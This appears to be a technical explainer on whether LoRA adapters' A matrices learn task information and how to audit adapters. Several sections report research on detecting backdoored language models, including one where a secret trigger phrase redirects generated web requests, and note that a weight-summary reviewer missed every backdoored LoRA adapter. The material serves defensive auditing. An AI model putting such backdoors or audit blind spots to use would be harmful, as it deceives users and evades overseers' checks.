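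One hypothesis is that an update's required output directions change more during training than its input directions do. Freezing A would then do little harm if A starts with suitable directions. *TLoRA* (2026) uses information about the task to choose A's starting value, then freezes A, and reports that training A as well makes very little difference. The frozen A has zero displacement but still contains information about the task.

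### Why a usable random A isn't proof that a trained A learned nothing

Zhu and colleagues give a simple case that explains why a random A can work. Suppose the layer's inputs all lie in an r-dimensional space, so that every input is x = Fz, where F is a fixed n × r matrix and z holds r numbers. Take any trained pair A and B, however much A has learned, and define

B′ = BAF(A0F)⁻¹

Then B′A0x equals BAx for every such input, provided A0F is invertible, which it almost always is for a random A0, so B can learn whatever A would have learned. The success of a random A is therefore evidence that the inputs are redundant. It does not show where an ordinary run, which trains both matrices, stores what it learns.

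Zhang and colleagues state a broader result, that training one matrix is as expressive as training both. This can't be true of the matrices themselves, because every row of B′A0 is a combination of A0's rows, while a trained BA can have rows that aren't. The result can hold approximately for the outputs if the inputs are close to low-dimensional.

Testing whether a particular adapter uses what A learned requires changing A in that adapter. Liao and Yu's measurements suggest that, with their usual initialization, replacing A with A0 while keeping B would change the adapter's output by about 22% of its size in Llama 3.2-1B and 28% in Llama 3-8B. They also suggest that, with their smaller initialization, the same replacement would remove most of the output. These estimates are for the adapter's output, and accuracy could be more or less sensitive to the replacement.

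### Why B alone is not enough

Even if A never changes during training, B's effect depends on it. The adapter adds column k of B to the layer's output in proportion to the dot product of row k of A and the input, so A determines which inputs produce each output direction. Pairing a trained B with an A0 from another seed would keep the same output directions but add them in response to unrelated inputs.

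This matters most for conditional behaviour, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers in fully fine-tuned models by measuring how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token, relative to clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This evidence was on the input side of the weight change, which in an adapter means A and the way B combines A's rows. It only correlated with the backdoor, since restoring all the scanned weights left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

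B's individual columns are also ambiguous, because B can undo any invertible mixing of A's rows without changing BA. Similarly, two ordinary training runs on the same task with different seeds can produce B matrices with similar column spaces but quite different columns.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before they try to read an adapter. They use a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular unit columns Q and a small square matrix R:

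B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

so that

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. Its singular value decomposition splits BA into at most r components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Every pair of A and B with the same product gives the same components, apart from signs and ties between equal strengths. In their timing test, this method took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full BA.

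Han and colleagues then trained a network to predict facts about an adapter from these components. For image adapters trained on faces with particular attributes, it recovered the attributes with a macro-F1 of 50.4 out of 100, while the best network that read the raw matrices scored 15.6. For adapters trained on science questions, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.32 points, against 0.77. When the researchers removed the canonical form, performance fell close to that of the raw-matrix networks. For language adapters trained on different emotions, the macro-F1 was only 5.7, though this was still the best result.

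So BA often contains recoverable information about training, but these experiments don't show which part of BA it comes from. The network could be using A's displacement, B's output directions, or the way B weights a random A. The network also learned from many labelled adapters for the same or a very similar base model, and someone auditing a single unfamiliar adapter may not have such a collection.

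### Reading the activations that A produces

Rank-1 adapters are easier to interpret because A is a single row, ambiguous only in scale and sign. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on all seven weight matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks.

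For each token, every adapted matrix gives one number, the product of A's row and the input, so the whole adapter gives 448. Ward and colleagues collected the text on which each number was largest and had a language model describe what the examples had in common. One number was large on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. About 22% of the numbers had a single clear meaning, roughly the same share as for neurons in the model's MLP layers, but the adapter's numbers were more often tied to mathematical symbols and reasoning phrases than the neurons were.

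The comparison with neurons doesn't show that A learned these meanings. A random row also responds more strongly to some text than to other text, and a language model might find a theme in its top examples. Running the same procedure on A0 would show how much of the interpretability came from training. The causal evidence is also weak. Ward and colleagues had to steer the model along these directions at more than fifty times the normal strength to see a noticeable effect, and they call the results inconclusive.

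### A backdoor that a weight summary missed

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared reading the weights with running the model. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code for web requests. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored versions sent the request to a different host. A script wrote a one-page summary of the tokens that the weight change affected most, and a language model, GPT-6 Astra, used the page to classify the update as suspicious or not.

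The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut then gave the reviewer a different page, listing the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely than the base model did on six ordinary tasks without the trigger. From this page, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and only 1 of 48 clean ones. The adapters had learned the backdoor, and it was visible in their behaviour even on prompts without the trigger.

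Bulut limits the result to one summary page and two LoRA configurations, and says it does not show that adapters are unreadable from their weights. The more informative of the page's two tables covered the last MLP layer, which neither configuration adapted, so that table was empty. The other used only output directions and left out changes to the query and key matrices. "Invalid", the word that revealed the redirect, appeared in it for just 7 of the 48 adapters. The experiment therefore tested only whether the output side of an adapter can be read, not what A contains. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knew about either method, and a backdoor that left no trace on ordinary prompts would probably go undetected by the output comparison too.

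### Checks for someone who controls the training

The most useful precaution is to save A0. At rank 16 and width 4,096, each matrix takes about 260 kilobytes in 32-bit precision. Saving only the random seed takes less space but is less reliable, because the same seed gives the same A0 only if the software draws the matrices by the same method and in the same order. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, for instance, drew A0 for one module after another from a single generator, so adapting an extra layer could change every A0 drawn after it.

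The record should also include the optimizer's exact name, A's and B's learning rates, the schedule, the number of steps, the batch size, epsilon, the decay coefficient, alpha, gradient clipping, the numerical precision, and whether the loss was summed or averaged over tokens. These settings determine how far noise alone could have moved A. For AdamW, they also determine the decay factor Γ, which is needed to calculate the gradients' contribution, A − ΓA0.

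Someone inspecting A can apply this difference, R, to inputs from the base model. For each input x, they divide the typical size of the entries of Rx by the product of the typical size of R's entries and the length of x. This ratio is about 1 if R is unrelated to x, and it is 64 in the example with changes of 0.001. A high ratio shows that A moved towards the inputs, but not that it learned the task, because the noise in A's gradient is also a combination of inputs.

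A control run on shuffled labels helps show whether A's movement reflects the link between prompts and answers. It starts from the same A0 and uses the same prompts in the same order, but pairs them with answers from other prompts. If A moves as far as in the original run and in similar directions, its movement probably reflects the prompts or the optimizer rather than that link. The control is imperfect because the model can still learn the style of the answers, and the loss may stay higher, which changes the gradients.

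The most direct test is to replace A with ΓA0, keep B, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, A may have learned something the behaviour needs, or A may have moved at random and B adapted to it during training. Retraining B with A frozen at A0 helps to tell these explanations apart.

| Behaviour after replacing A | Behaviour after retraining B on A0 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
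| Stays | Not needed | This adapter doesn't rely on A's movement |
| Disappears | Returns | B had adapted to the new A, but the task doesn't require A to train |
| Disappears | Does not return | The task requires A to train, at this rank and run length |

### When A0 is unknown

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither A0 nor the seed, but may be able to recover A0 by guessing the seed, because many scripts use popular ones such as 0 or 42. Even a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the adapter's A and the regenerated A0 would confirm the guess. If the same developer released two adapters with the same seed and decay, subtracting one A from the other removes A0, even if it is unknown.

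The size of A's entries can show roughly how far A moved. PEFT's default initialization keeps every entry between -1/√n and 1/√n, so any entry outside that range must have moved. At width 4,096, about 8% of the entries would be outside it after 1,000 steps of noise drift at a learning rate of 0.0001. This test doesn't work if A0 was Gaussian or if someone has merged or rescaled the adapter.

Researchers can also look for aligned changes without A0 by running A on many inputs from the base model and comparing its responses with those of fresh random matrices of the same size. In the example, the shift of 4.1 is about seven times the typical response, so it would stand out even in a search over every token in the vocabulary. A shift of 0.0003 per entry would be only about twice the typical response, so it would not stand out in such a search.

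None of these tests can show that A learned nothing, because a small change may align with an input that the inspector never tries. But two of the methods above don't require separating A from A0. W2T's components describe the whole update BA, and Bulut's output comparison needs only twelve passes through the two models. For an adapter of unknown origin, it is better to start with these methods than to check whether A looks random.
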